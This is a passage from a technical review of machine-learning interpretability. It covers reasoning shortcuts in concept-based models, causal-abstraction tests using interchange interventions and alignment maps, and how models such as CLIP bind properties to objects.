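| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The model trained with digit labels but no separate rule training scored 0.40 on the unseen pairs. Misread digits are unlikely to be the cause, because the model reads each digit separately. Its reading of a 4 can't depend on the digit next to it, unlike the bird model, which misread wings in unfamiliar combinations. The model that received both kinds of training also scored 0.97 on the same pairs, which would be impossible if it often misread digits.

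The design of the rule contributed to this failure. The part of the model that computes the label has a separate weight for each pair of digit values, so training on some pairs does little to set the weights for the others. A simpler rule might have worked on the unseen pairs. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn the right concepts and the wrong rule, but not how often models with other designs do so.

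### Remedies that fix one half

The table also shows why common remedies fall short. Full concept labels force α to be correct but don't determine β. If two concepts nearly always occur together, the rule can rely on either. Training the rule on true concepts doesn't stop the model from feeding it the wrong ones. Combining the two remedies worked best, but the learned rule still scored only 0.69 when the researchers tested it directly on the unseen pairs, and results varied widely between training runs.

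Several remedies need no extra labels. One makes the model reconstruct the image from its concepts, which should discourage it from merging digits that look different. Another rewards it for using all its concept values equally often. A third, contrastive learning, trains it to assign the same concepts to altered copies of one image and different concepts to different images. On the parity and scene tasks, none of these remedies made the concepts or the rule noticeably more accurate, even in combination. Contrastive learning did stop the model from merging digits, but a model can keep digits separate and still learn the wrong concepts. For example, if it reads every 3 as a 5 and every 5 as a 3, it still gets the parity of every sum right.

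Training one set of concepts on several tasks can help, because each task rules out different shortcuts. A model that has to report both the sum and its parity can't discard everything except parity. Finding enough tasks that need the same concepts is difficult.

### Checking whether a known rule fixes the concepts

When the rule is already known, a computer can check for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this check as a constraint problem. Each of the network's outputs should stand for one concept, and the rules constrain which concepts the outputs can stand for. If exactly one assignment of concepts to outputs satisfies all the constraints, the task has no shortcuts.

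In the simplest example, a network's four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. The intended assignment (0, 1, 2, 3) satisfies both constraints, but so does (0, 2, 1, 3), which swaps 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy the constraints, so seven are shortcuts.

Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts must pass a test of every swap of two concepts, but a task with shortcuts can pass it too. Suppose three outputs must each be one more than the previous one, counting 0, 1, 2 and then starting again at 0. Swapping any two values breaks the pattern, but (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy it. An auditor who looked only for pairs of confused concepts would miss the two shortcuts, which shift all three values at once.

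Proving that a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete in general. A given shortcut is easy to verify, but no known algorithm can quickly rule out shortcuts in every case. A few concept labels can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. In the four-digit example, specifying what the first two outputs should stand for leaves only the intended assignment.

The researchers searched for shortcuts in eight benchmark tasks. Requiring a one-to-one assignment removed every shortcut in two of them. Both driving tasks still had at least 10,000, where the search stopped. One automatic repair method fixed the meaning of one output at a time until no shortcuts remained. In one driving task it had to add 21 such constraints, as many as the network has outputs, so it amounted to specifying every concept by hand. Neither of the two repair methods they tried worked on the other driving task.

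These counts are upper limits. For the driving tasks, Takemura and colleagues used constraints from only two to eight artificial examples, and a full training set could eliminate many of the shortcuts. The analysis also assumes that the rule is known and correct, so it doesn't apply to a model that learns the right concepts but the wrong rule.

### Uncertainty as an alternative to avoidance

If the data fit two readings of a concept equally well, a model could divide its confidence between them. This doesn't remove the shortcut, but it warns users not to rely on the concept. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026) propose a simple way to do this for a known rule in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*. They find every rearrangement of the concepts that leaves the label unchanged, then average the model's predictions over all of them.

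In the main experiment, a network learned from digits 0 to 5 with only three labels: one for 0, one shared by 1 and 2, and one shared by 3, 4 and 5. Suppose that, given a 5, it assigns a probability of 0.90 to 3, 0.06 to 4 and 0.04 to 5. The label doesn't distinguish these three digits, so the method averages over all six ways of rearranging them, which gives each a probability of one third. The group's total probability stays the same, so the predicted label does too.

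Averaging reduced the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) on the ambiguous digits from 0.588 to 0.013, while the label score stayed at 0.996. An ensemble of several networks trained to disagree with one another had a calibration error of 0.102 at its best setting that preserved label accuracy.

The averaged model's uncertainty reflects the ambiguity, but the model is no better at reading the digits. If the original network had happened to learn 3, 4 and 5 correctly, averaging would have discarded what it learned. The method also requires knowing which rearrangements preserve the label, and here that came directly from the known rule.

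A model with the right concepts and the wrong rule would need to be uncertain about the rule. The zebra network, for example, would need to split its confidence on horses between "zebra" and "not a zebra". Averaging over interpretations of the concepts can't produce that uncertainty.

### Models that state how concepts relate

A natural response is to have the model display its rule, so that nobody has to infer it from the outputs. Early concept-based models did this only for the last step, from concepts to label, and usually predicted the concepts independently of one another. In 2024, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik examined whether such models learn relations between concepts on their own. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) summarises their result as showing that the representations in concept embedding models failed to capture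 relations that were already known. Several newer designs build relations between concepts into the model.

The Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner, which Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, learns logical rules that define some concepts in terms of others. It works in three steps:

1. A neural network predicts a few starting concepts from the image, along with an embedding, a list of numbers that carries other information about the image.
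2. For each remaining concept, another network picks a rule from a learned memory, using the embedding and the concepts already predicted. A typical rule is "C is true if A is true and B is false".
3. The model applies the chosen rule to the concepts.

Anyone can read the rules in the memory, and software can check them against requirements. If every stored rule for "zebra" requires "striped", the model can never label an animal as a zebra while its "striped" concept is off. This holds even for combinations of concepts missing from the training data, and no test on ordinary data could guarantee that.

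However, the network that picks the rules is opaque, and its choice can determine the answer. Suppose the memory holds the rules "zebra if striped" and "zebra if not striped". Exactly one of these conditions holds for any animal, so the network can produce either answer by choosing between the rules, whatever the value of the "striped" concept. Debot and colleagues prove that with at least two rules per concept, their model can match any neural classifier, regardless of which concepts are on the list. When the concepts don't determine the answer, the missing information has to come through the choice of rule. Each displayed rule then accurately describes the last step, but the reason the network chose it remains hidden.

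*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) makes the step from concepts to label more expressive by replacing the usual weighted sum of concepts with a weighted sum of logical combinations, such as "A and B" or "exactly one of A and B". The model learns which of 16 logical operations to apply to each pair of concepts. On synthetic data with known rules, it recovered every rule exactly, including "exactly one of A and B", which a weighted sum of the two concepts can't express. It classified 81.1% of bird photographs correctly, compared with 75.2% for a standard concept bottleneck model.

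A model that can express the right rule may still learn a wrong one if both fit the data. In the zebra task, the model could learn and display "B alone" instead of "A and B". Displaying the rule is still useful, because an auditor who reads "B alone" can predict the mistake on horses without having a photograph of a horse.

The displayed rules are harder to assess with real photographs because nobody knows the correct ones. Vemuri and colleagues found that pairing concepts at random worked as well as learning the pairs. Two models with different random pairs could therefore be equally accurate but display different formulas for the same bird, so a formula describes one trained model rather than what defines the species.

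The concepts also come from the same kind of network as before. Vemuri and colleagues report that their model gave birds of the same species more similar concept scores than the standard model did, and they interpret this as better alignment. Leakage could also make scores more similar within a species.

### Where an explicit relation can still fail

Hill and colleagues build a model that relates general concepts, such as "contains fruit", to their sub-concepts, such as "contains apples". They first train a concept embedding model on general concepts only, then use sparse autoencoders to find sub-concepts in its embeddings. A second model represents each general concept through its sub-concepts.

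Their user study tested the relations between concepts separately from the concepts themselves. An automatic system named the sub-concepts found on ImageNet photographs, and 20 participants judged the results. They accepted the named sub-concept as an example of its general concept, or as the same thing, in 67.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% for randomly chosen words. But they agreed that an image showed the sub-concept the method had assigned to it in only 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random images. A relation between two names can be correct even if the detectors are misnamed, since apples are a kind of fruit whether or not the detector named "apples" responds to them.

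The model's arithmetic doesn't fully enforce the relation either. It estimates the probability of a general concept as ½(*p*⁺ + 1 − *p*⁻), where *p*⁺ is the probability of the most likely sub-concept that implies the general one, and *p*⁻ is the probability of the most likely sub-concept that excludes it. If "contains apples" has a probability of 0.8 and a sub-concept of "no fruit" has a probability of 0.9, the probability of "contains fruit" is ½(0.8 + 1 − 0.9) = 0.45. The model would then predict apples but no fruit, though training should make such contradictions rare.

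Even a fully explicit and correct rule does not determine what the concepts mean. Bortolotti and colleagues included one model with the correct rule built in. It scored 0.99 on labels in both the parity task and the scene task, but only 0.43 and 0.25, respectively, on concepts. The self-driving car has the same fault, even though every step from "red light" to "stop" is correct and open to inspection.

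A concept audit checks whether a model has the expected concepts, and an explicit rule shows how the model combines them. Together they can justify the conclusion that the model derives its answer from the expected concepts in the expected way, but only if the concepts remain accurate in combinations that training left out and no information reaches the answer by another route, such as leaky scores or a hidden choice between rules. Few networks in current use have an explicit rule to read, so for most of them an auditor has to propose a rule and then test whether the network follows it.

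## Causal abstraction: testing a proposed rule inside the network

To test a proposed rule, a researcher can write it as a small causal model, a set of named variables with a formula for calculating each one from the others. The researcher guesses which part of the network represents each variable, then changes a variable in the causal model, makes the matching change in the network, and compares the two outputs. If the outputs agree for every such change, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network.

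Most of these tests use interchange interventions, which combine a base input with a source input:

1. Run the causal model on the source and record the value of one variable.
2. Run it on the base, but replace that variable's value with the recorded one. The result is the prediction.
3. Run the network on the source and copy the activations at the site that should hold the variable.
4. Run the network on the base, paste the copied activations into the same site, and let the later layers finish.
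5. Compare the network's output with the prediction.

In the zebra task, the base could be a photograph of a zebra, the source a photograph of an elephant, and the variable "striped". Like ablating the stripes, this swap distinguishes "A and B" from "B alone", but it pastes in activations that the network produces for a real photograph.

### Adding three numbers

An article from the Stanford AI Lab, written by the method's developers, introduces causal abstraction with a network that adds three numbers perfectly. The network might add the first two numbers and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Both rules give the same total for every input, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them.

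Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 7). If the swapped site holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds the sum of the last two, the output should be 1 + 12 = 13. A detector that can read both sums can't distinguish these cases.

| What the swapped site holds | Output with source (4, 5, 7) | Output with source (4, 6, 8) |
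|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| The third number | 10 | 11 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 | 13 |
| The sum of the last two | 13 | 15 |
| The sum of the first and third | 13 | 14 |
| The total | 16 | 18 |

A single pair of inputs is not enough to test a proposed rule. With the source (4, 5, 7), an output of 13 fits two hypotheses. The source (4, 6, 8) distinguishes between them.

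Researchers summarise many such trials as interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested base–source pairs where the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's prediction. The score needs a baseline, because some swaps shouldn't change the answer. If the causal model predicts a change in only half the pairs, and the network answers every base input correctly, swapping a site that has no effect on the output still scores 50%.

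Atticus Geiger and three co-authors developed this approach for neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), building on a general theory of when one causal model summarises another. According to the Stanford article, their later work found networks that scored perfectly on ordinary tests but not on interchange interventions. These networks had learned good solutions that didn't follow the proposed rule. The researchers also turned the test into a training method that rewards a network for giving the predicted output after a swap.

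### Finding the site

The original method requires a researcher to guess where each variable is, and a large network has too many candidate sites to try them all. A variable may also be spread across many neurons that carry other information. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that distributed alignment search deals with this by learning a subspace, a small set of directions in a layer's activations, instead of choosing whole neurons.

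The search starts with a rotation *R*, which describes the same activations in new coordinates. For each pair of inputs, it rotates both sets of activations, replaces the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back. The network then finishes its computation, and the search adjusts *R*, but not the network's weights, to bring the output closer to the causal model's prediction. Researchers then measure the accuracy on pairs that weren't used in the search. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which studies how language models choose pronouns, describes a later version that also learns *k*.

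*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also applies the search to comparisons between quantities. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to cyclic concepts such as months and concludes that the language model Llama handles them with ordinary base-10 addition. Researchers have also used interchange interventions to study entity binding and multi-step questions.

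The search can fail, which makes its successes more informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carried digit in four-digit addition, training the search on 1,024 pairs of problems and testing it on 64 new pairs. Swapping the best subspace produced the exact predicted answer in 1.6% of test cases for one version of a model and 12.5% for another. This is evidence that the tested layers don't store the carry in a few directions, though the models could still represent it in another form.

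A successful test is harder to interpret than it was when researchers guessed where to intervene. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that current methods directly optimise interchange intervention accuracy, the measure researchers also use to judge them. A powerful search could therefore produce a high score even if the network doesn't follow the proposed rule.

### Any algorithm, any network

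Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) formalized this worry as a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their argument concerns the alignment map, the reversible function that converts activations into the coordinates where the swap takes place. An alignment map can be a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows much more complicated maps, such as a second neural network.

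*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a small circuit to show what a complicated map can do. The task is to answer "yes" if two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The proposed rule checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The circuit computes the answer directly from all four objects and stores it in D₂. It also stores whether the first pair matches in D₁, but nothing uses D₁.

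An alignment map can compare D₁ and D₂ even though the circuit does not, by defining a new variable, B₂, that is 1 when they are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ correctly indicates whether the second pair matches. Suppose both pairs match, so all three variables are 1. If an auditor sets D₁ to 0 and holds B₂ at 1, the map must also set D₂ to 0, and the answer changes to "no", as the rule predicts. In the original circuit, however, changing D₁ alone has no effect.

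Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, given five premises:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so no information about the input is lost.
3. Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to assign a separate site to each variable in the right order.
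5. The network solves the task.

Given premises 2 and 3, an unrestricted map can identify both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and set activations that make the network produce it. Both premises are fairly mild. The researchers show that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy premise 2, if we ignore rounding. Premise 3 can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

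The researchers also ran experiments, because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that a search would find it. They first trained a three-layer network on the task with two pairs. With rotations, accuracy for the rule that checks both pairs fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables had become harder to find there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even in a network with random weights.

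The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each sentence names two people, then describes one giving something to the other, but stops before the recipient's name. The proposed rule has an intermediate variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the rule with models of every size. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

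Not every search succeeded. In the task with two pairs, a rule that began by copying the first object stayed near 50% with all the maps, probably because the non-linear map was too small. But if a method can find a rule in a network that has learned nothing, it can't show that a trained network follows that rule. Simple maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, while complex maps may supply a rule the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

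### Three replies

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose with the model's accuracy during training and became nearly perfect only at the end. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. Linear maps therefore distinguished a trained network from an untrained one, as a useful test should.

This reply holds only if networks encode the relevant variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have them. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

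A less restrictive reply is to allow complex maps but penalise complexity. As training progressed, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a near-perfect score, which suggests reporting the simplest map that works. Probes raised the same problem, because a powerful probe can learn a concept itself instead of finding it in the activations. Researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do so for alignment maps either.

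The best reply is that the theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. A map that captured the order of the names should have worked with any names. Geiger and colleagues also argue that claims about a system's computations should be tied to generalisation and prediction.

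This test needs new inputs that differ in a way that shouldn't matter to the rule. Ordinary held-out data are not enough, because the misleading maps worked on new sentences with familiar names. Sutter and colleagues' objection therefore defeats a claim based on a high score alone, but not one based on a restricted map that also passes this test.

### One network, two explanations

Several rules can pass the same test, even without a complicated map. Suppose a network copies its three input numbers into three neurons and the next layer adds all three in one step. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), replacing the first two neurons' values with those from the source gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the rule "add the first two first" predicts. Replacing the last two instead gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, as the rule "add the last two first" predicts. Both rules score 100% on every pair of inputs,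 but the network never calculates either partial sum.

Requiring the partial sum to be in a single neuron would exclude both rules, because swapping one neuron gives 9 or 10. But using a rotation would allow both again. A rotation could describe the first two neurons by their sum and difference. Replacing the base's sum of 3 with the source's 9, while keeping the difference the same, changes the layer from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3), and the output is again 12. A different rotation works for the last two neurons.

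Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that researchers can align many algorithms with the same neural network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one alignment map can connect the same causal model to the same network, so an algorithm's location in the network isn't unique either.

The two addition rules predict the same network outputs, so an auditor who only needs those predictions can use either. But the test can't support a claim that the network adds one particular pair first. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, so a claim that a network follows a rule is incomplete unless it specifies which maps are permitted.

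### Misleading directions

Linear subspaces can also produce an effect that doesn't occur when the network runs normally. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. The subspace in that case combines a direction that varies with the concept but has no effect on the output with a dormant direction that affects the output but doesn't vary with the concept.

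For example, neuron *p* might be +1 for striped animals and −1 for others. The later layers don't use *p*, so swapping its value between a striped and an unstriped animal doesn't change the answer. Neuron *q* is 0 on every normal input, but setting it to 1 would change the answer. Suppose the search chooses the diagonal direction between *p* and *q*. Written as (*p*, *q*), the source is (1, 0) and the base is (−1, 0). Replacing the base's component along the diagonal with the source's moves the base to (0, 1). This turns *q* on, so the answer changes, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the network uses "striped".

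Makelov and colleagues considered such interventions unfaithful because they rely on a direction the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that this doesn't prove an intervention unfaithful, because a direction the network uses can also overlap with directions that later layers ignore.

*Parasite Features* broadens the objection. The second direction doesn't have to be dormant, as long as the network doesn't normally connect it to the first. The researchers tested a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural, so "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". They used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, which could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. Swapping one coordinate then changed the verb as the rule predicted. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.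 The researchers also proved that misleading features can exist for linear maps under certain conditions, and for rotations under stricter ones.

Nobody would believe the gender rule, but the same problem can affect a plausible one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves carrying a 1 and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rotations couldn't produce this effect reliably, but the more flexible map could. Several further checks suggested that the model wasn't using the variable the map had found:

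- Moving in one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one. Moving in a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For a feature that a model really used, the number of a sentence's subject, the two directions lined up.
- Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
- The map could also use the presence of a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no real carry would do.

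The small drop after removal isn't conclusive on its own, but together with the other checks it is strong evidence that a high score was misleading even though the map was nearly linear and the rule was sensible.

### Testing the tests

In a trained network, nobody knows the true rule, so it is hard to tell which measures of an explanation work. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty measures on ten systems with known explanations. These included a gas, a population of predators and prey, logic circuits, a transformer compiled from a known program and a simulated 6502 processor. For each system, the researchers wrote a correct explanation and at least one subtly wrong one.

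Measures based on causal abstraction separated the correct explanations from the wrong ones most reliably. The researchers then designed six harder cases, in which the wrong explanation fits ordinary observations or fails only under particular interventions. Probing accuracy and the other measures that don't use interventions couldn't detect the errors consistently. This is direct evidence that being able to read variables from a network doesn't establish how they are related.

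Interchange intervention accuracy detected two of the six errors. In one of these, the system computes *m* = 2*x* + 1 and *y* = 3*x* + 2 separately from the same input. In the wrong explanation, *y* is computed from *m* as *y* = 1.5*m* + 0.5, which gives the right *y* for every input. When *x* = 1, *m* is 3 and *y* is 5. If the explanation were correct, replacing *m* with 5, its value when *x* = 2, would raise *y* to 8, but the system still outputs 5.

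The measure missed a wrong intermediate value because it compares only final outputs. The true system doubles *x* to get *m*, then adds 3. The explanation triples *x* to get *m*, multiplies by two thirds, and adds 3. When *m* is replaced with its value from a run where *x* = 6, both output 15, although that value is 12 in the system and 18 in the explanation. The other missed cases were a model with the wrong causal direction and two explanations that left out a variable affecting the output.

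Méloux and colleagues propose a measure, causal abstraction error, which detected all six errors. It sets one or more variables to chosen values in both the system and the explanation, compares their intermediate and final results, and averages the mismatch over many trials. It also randomly disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Without these disturbances, the measure missed both cases with an omitted variable. In one, two supposedly irrelevant variables could turn the output on only when their values differed, which never happened in normal operation.

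Changing several variables at once can reveal interactions that single changes miss. Suppose a network stores "striped" at three sites and follows the majority. All three sites are on for a zebra and off for an elephant. Replacing one site's value with its value from the other animal leaves the majority unchanged, so the answer stays the same for either animal. Every single-site test would be consistent with the false explanation that these sites don't matter. Replacing two values together reverses the majority and changes the answer.

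Brains show similar effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes an experiment on mice that were planning a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, its activity pattern quickly recovered. When they silenced both halves, it didn't recover before the planning period ended. Only silencing both halves showed that each could restore the other.

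None of the six controlled cases in the validation study isolates the benefit of joint interventions, so the study supports them less directly than it supports disturbing omitted parts. The study also used a hand-built alignment for every measure, and an auditor of a trained network wouldn't have one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still construct a complicated alignment that passes their measure.

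In the study, about 30 interventions were usually enough to detect a wrong explanation. In the compiled transformer, the number needed depended on how rarely the explanation failed, not on the size of the network. Detecting an explanation that is wrong on one input in a thousand therefore takes thousands of interventions, unless the auditor can guess where it fails.

### What a convincing test must include

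Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component affects the behaviour, showing what it does, and showing how several components depend on one another. A claim about a composition rule requires all three, and a single accuracy score gives only part of the evidence. A convincing test needs to include:

1. **Rival rules.** The auditor should write down at least two causal models and choose base and source inputs for which their predictions differ. If no inputs separate them, the conclusion should cover both.
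2. **A restricted map and controls.** The auditor should decide which maps are allowed before seeing the scores, then run the same search on an untrained network and on a rule the network couldn't be following. A high score means little if these controls do almost as well.
3. **Inputs that differ in irrelevant ways.** A map fitted on some names, objects or numbers should still work on others.
4. **Different sources with the same value.** In the addition example, a sum of 9 should have the same effect whether it comes from 4 + 5 or 2 + 7. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, illustrate the problem with total cholesterol, which combines one type that raises the rate of heart disease with another that lowers it. Setting the total to a given value has no definite effect, because the effect depends on the mix.
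5. **Checks beyond the final output.** The intermediate variables should also change as predicted, including when the auditor changes several at once. Disturbing the parts that the rule leaves out should make no difference.
6. **Evidence from normal operation.** Removing the proposed variable should impair the task in the way the rule predicts. If it doesn't, the auditor needs evidence that another component has compensated.

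Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stricter standard, under which each step of the causal model must correspond to a particular part of the network's computation. For the addition network, the auditor would have to predict the results of swaps and also match two steps separately, the one that forms the partial sum and the one that adds the remaining number. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet this standard.

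## Binding: which property belongs to which object

A causal model of a single object needs one variable for its colour and one for its shape. A model of several objects needs a colour and a shape for each, plus a record of which colour goes with which shape, called binding. A list of concepts leaves out binding, so a picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same list as a picture of a blue square and a red circle.

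The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of objects. If a scene has *n* objects, each with a different colour and shape, the first colour can go with any of *n* shapes, the second with any of the remaining *n* − 1, and so on. So *n*! scenes share the same list of concepts, which is 24 scenes for four objects and 40,320 for eight.

An auditor could avoid this problem by treating "red square" as a single concept. With eight colours and eight shapes, that takes 64 detectors instead of 16, and together they distinguish all 24 scenes. But each added property multiplies the number of detectors, so three properties with 50 values each would take 125,000, one for each possible object.

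### Binding information in bits

An exact definition comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. Let F be the list of features present in a scene, O the list of objects present, and Z the network's representation of the scene. Binding information is I(O;Z), the information Z carries about the objects. Some of it comes from the features alone, since a scene with no red in it can't contain a red square. The rest is

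I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z).

The subtraction works because anyone who knows the objects also knows the features. In the two-picture example, F is always the same, so only binding is uncertain. If the pictures are equally common, that uncertainty is 1 bit. For four objects with distinct colours and shapes, it is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, and a perfect list of the concepts present does not reduce it.

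Huang and colleagues estimated these quantities by training probes to predict which objects a scene contained, and used the probes' average log loss as their estimate of the remaining uncertainty. They tested DINOv2 on images of 18 objects drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape. The model produces activations for each patch and a single summary of the whole image.

| Representation | Probe | Share of binding information found | Share found beyond the features |
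|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention with quadratic readout | 92.2% | 94.1% |

A linear probe, the usual tool of a concept audit, would have missed nearly all the binding in the summary. The quadratic probe did much better because it can multiply activations. Most of what it detected was a colour reading multiplied by a shape reading. In a separate test on computer-drawn scenes, lowering the camera so that objects hid one another reduced the last measure from 58.7% to 45.0%. Huang and colleagues caution that a model may be unable to use the information their probes decode.

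### CLIP and the bag of concepts

CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, has binding information that it hardly uses. One encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for a caption. CLIP scores the match by the angle between the two embeddings. Researchers say it behaves like a bag of concepts, because the score depends on which concepts appear and hardly at all on how they are combined.

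In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether CLIP could match computer-generated scenes of two objects to the right caption rather than one with the objects' properties swapped. CLIP was right 50% to 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained linear probes on each encoder separately to identify a property of a given object, such as the colour of the cube. On combinations not seen in training, the probes were 95% to 99% accurate for images and 99% to 100% accurate for text.

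The study compares these figures with random guessing among all possible values, which succeeds 12% or 25% of the time. A stricter baseline is about 50%, because a probe that had information only about which two colours were in the scene could pick one of them. The researchers also trained encoders to recognise colours without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders still scored 66% for images and 85% for text, compared with 96% and 100% for CLIP on the same kind of scenes. The evidence for binding is therefore good for CLIP's image encoder but less decisive for its text encoder.

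The two encoders appear to store the binding in different directions. Koishigarina and colleagues left both unchanged and multiplied the text embeddings by one learned matrix, which they trained with swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy on the caption test rose to 94–97%. On a benchmark of real photographs, where the wrong captions have words swapped, it rose from 62% to 74%. They suggest that the binding in the two encoders was never aligned because CLIP's training didn't require it.

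A better readout doesn't always recover so much. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP on pairs of photographs showing the same objects in different arrangements. CLIP matched both photographs correctly for 4 of 410 pairs. A scorer that used the same frozen features but learned to match words with image patches did so for 17. The features may lack the layout, or this scorer may have failed to extract it.

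Some researchers look for the cause of binding errors in neurons that respond to several features. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) asked CLIP for "a green square" in a picture of a red square and a green circle, and found that its attention split between the two. But across pairs of features, shared neurons correlated only weakly with poor separation.

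### Why CLIP's binding doesn't extend to new objects

A matrix can align two encoders on familiar objects, but aligning them on new combinations requires both encoders to build objects from concepts in compatible ways. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied this through the binding function, which maps the concepts in a scene to the scene's embedding.

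Researchers found that CLIP's embedding of a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of two vectors, one for each object. When they subtracted one object's vector and added another's, the result retrieved the intended scene 94% to 100% of the time across three image collections. This additive structure explains why probes can recover the objects.

The object vectors can't themselves be simple sums of concept vectors, because (red + square) + (blue + circle) equals (blue + square) + (red + circle). Each object vector needs something extra that depends on the combination. To find out whether this extra part follows a rule, Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP in three steps:

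1. They trained a small neural network to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from the colours and shapes of its two objects.
2. They showed it between 10% and 90% of the possible objects during training.
3. They had it predict embeddings for scenes made only of the remaining objects, then used probes to read the concepts and objects from its predictions.

If CLIP combined concepts by a simple rule, the small network should have learned it. Its predictions contained the right concepts more than 80% of the time once training covered over 30% of the objects. But for image embeddings, they never contained the right objects more than 20% of the time, even with 4,096 hidden units. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's mapping differs from one combination to the next, so its two encoders are unlikely to produce matching embeddings for an object they haven't learned.

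Failing to find a simple rule doesn't prove that none exists, and the paper acknowledges that its measure of complexity depends on the method used to approximate the mapping. But the same test did find simple rules in pairs of encoders trained from scratch on symbolic scenes, where the share of possible objects that appeared in training was varied. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them before they could recognise new ones reliably. With 125,000, accuracy on new objects rose from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage increased from 30% to 40%. Small networks could predict the successful models' embeddings, including for scenes made of new objects.

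Multiplication described these models much better than addition. Suppose one picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and another shows a blue square and a red circle. Let red and square each be +1, and blue and circle each be −1. Adding all four numbers gives 0 for both pictures, so the sum can't distinguish them. Multiplying colour by shape within each object and then adding the products gives (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2 for the first picture and (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −2 for the second. Because the rule uses the same four numbers for every combination, it also applies to objects the model has never seen.

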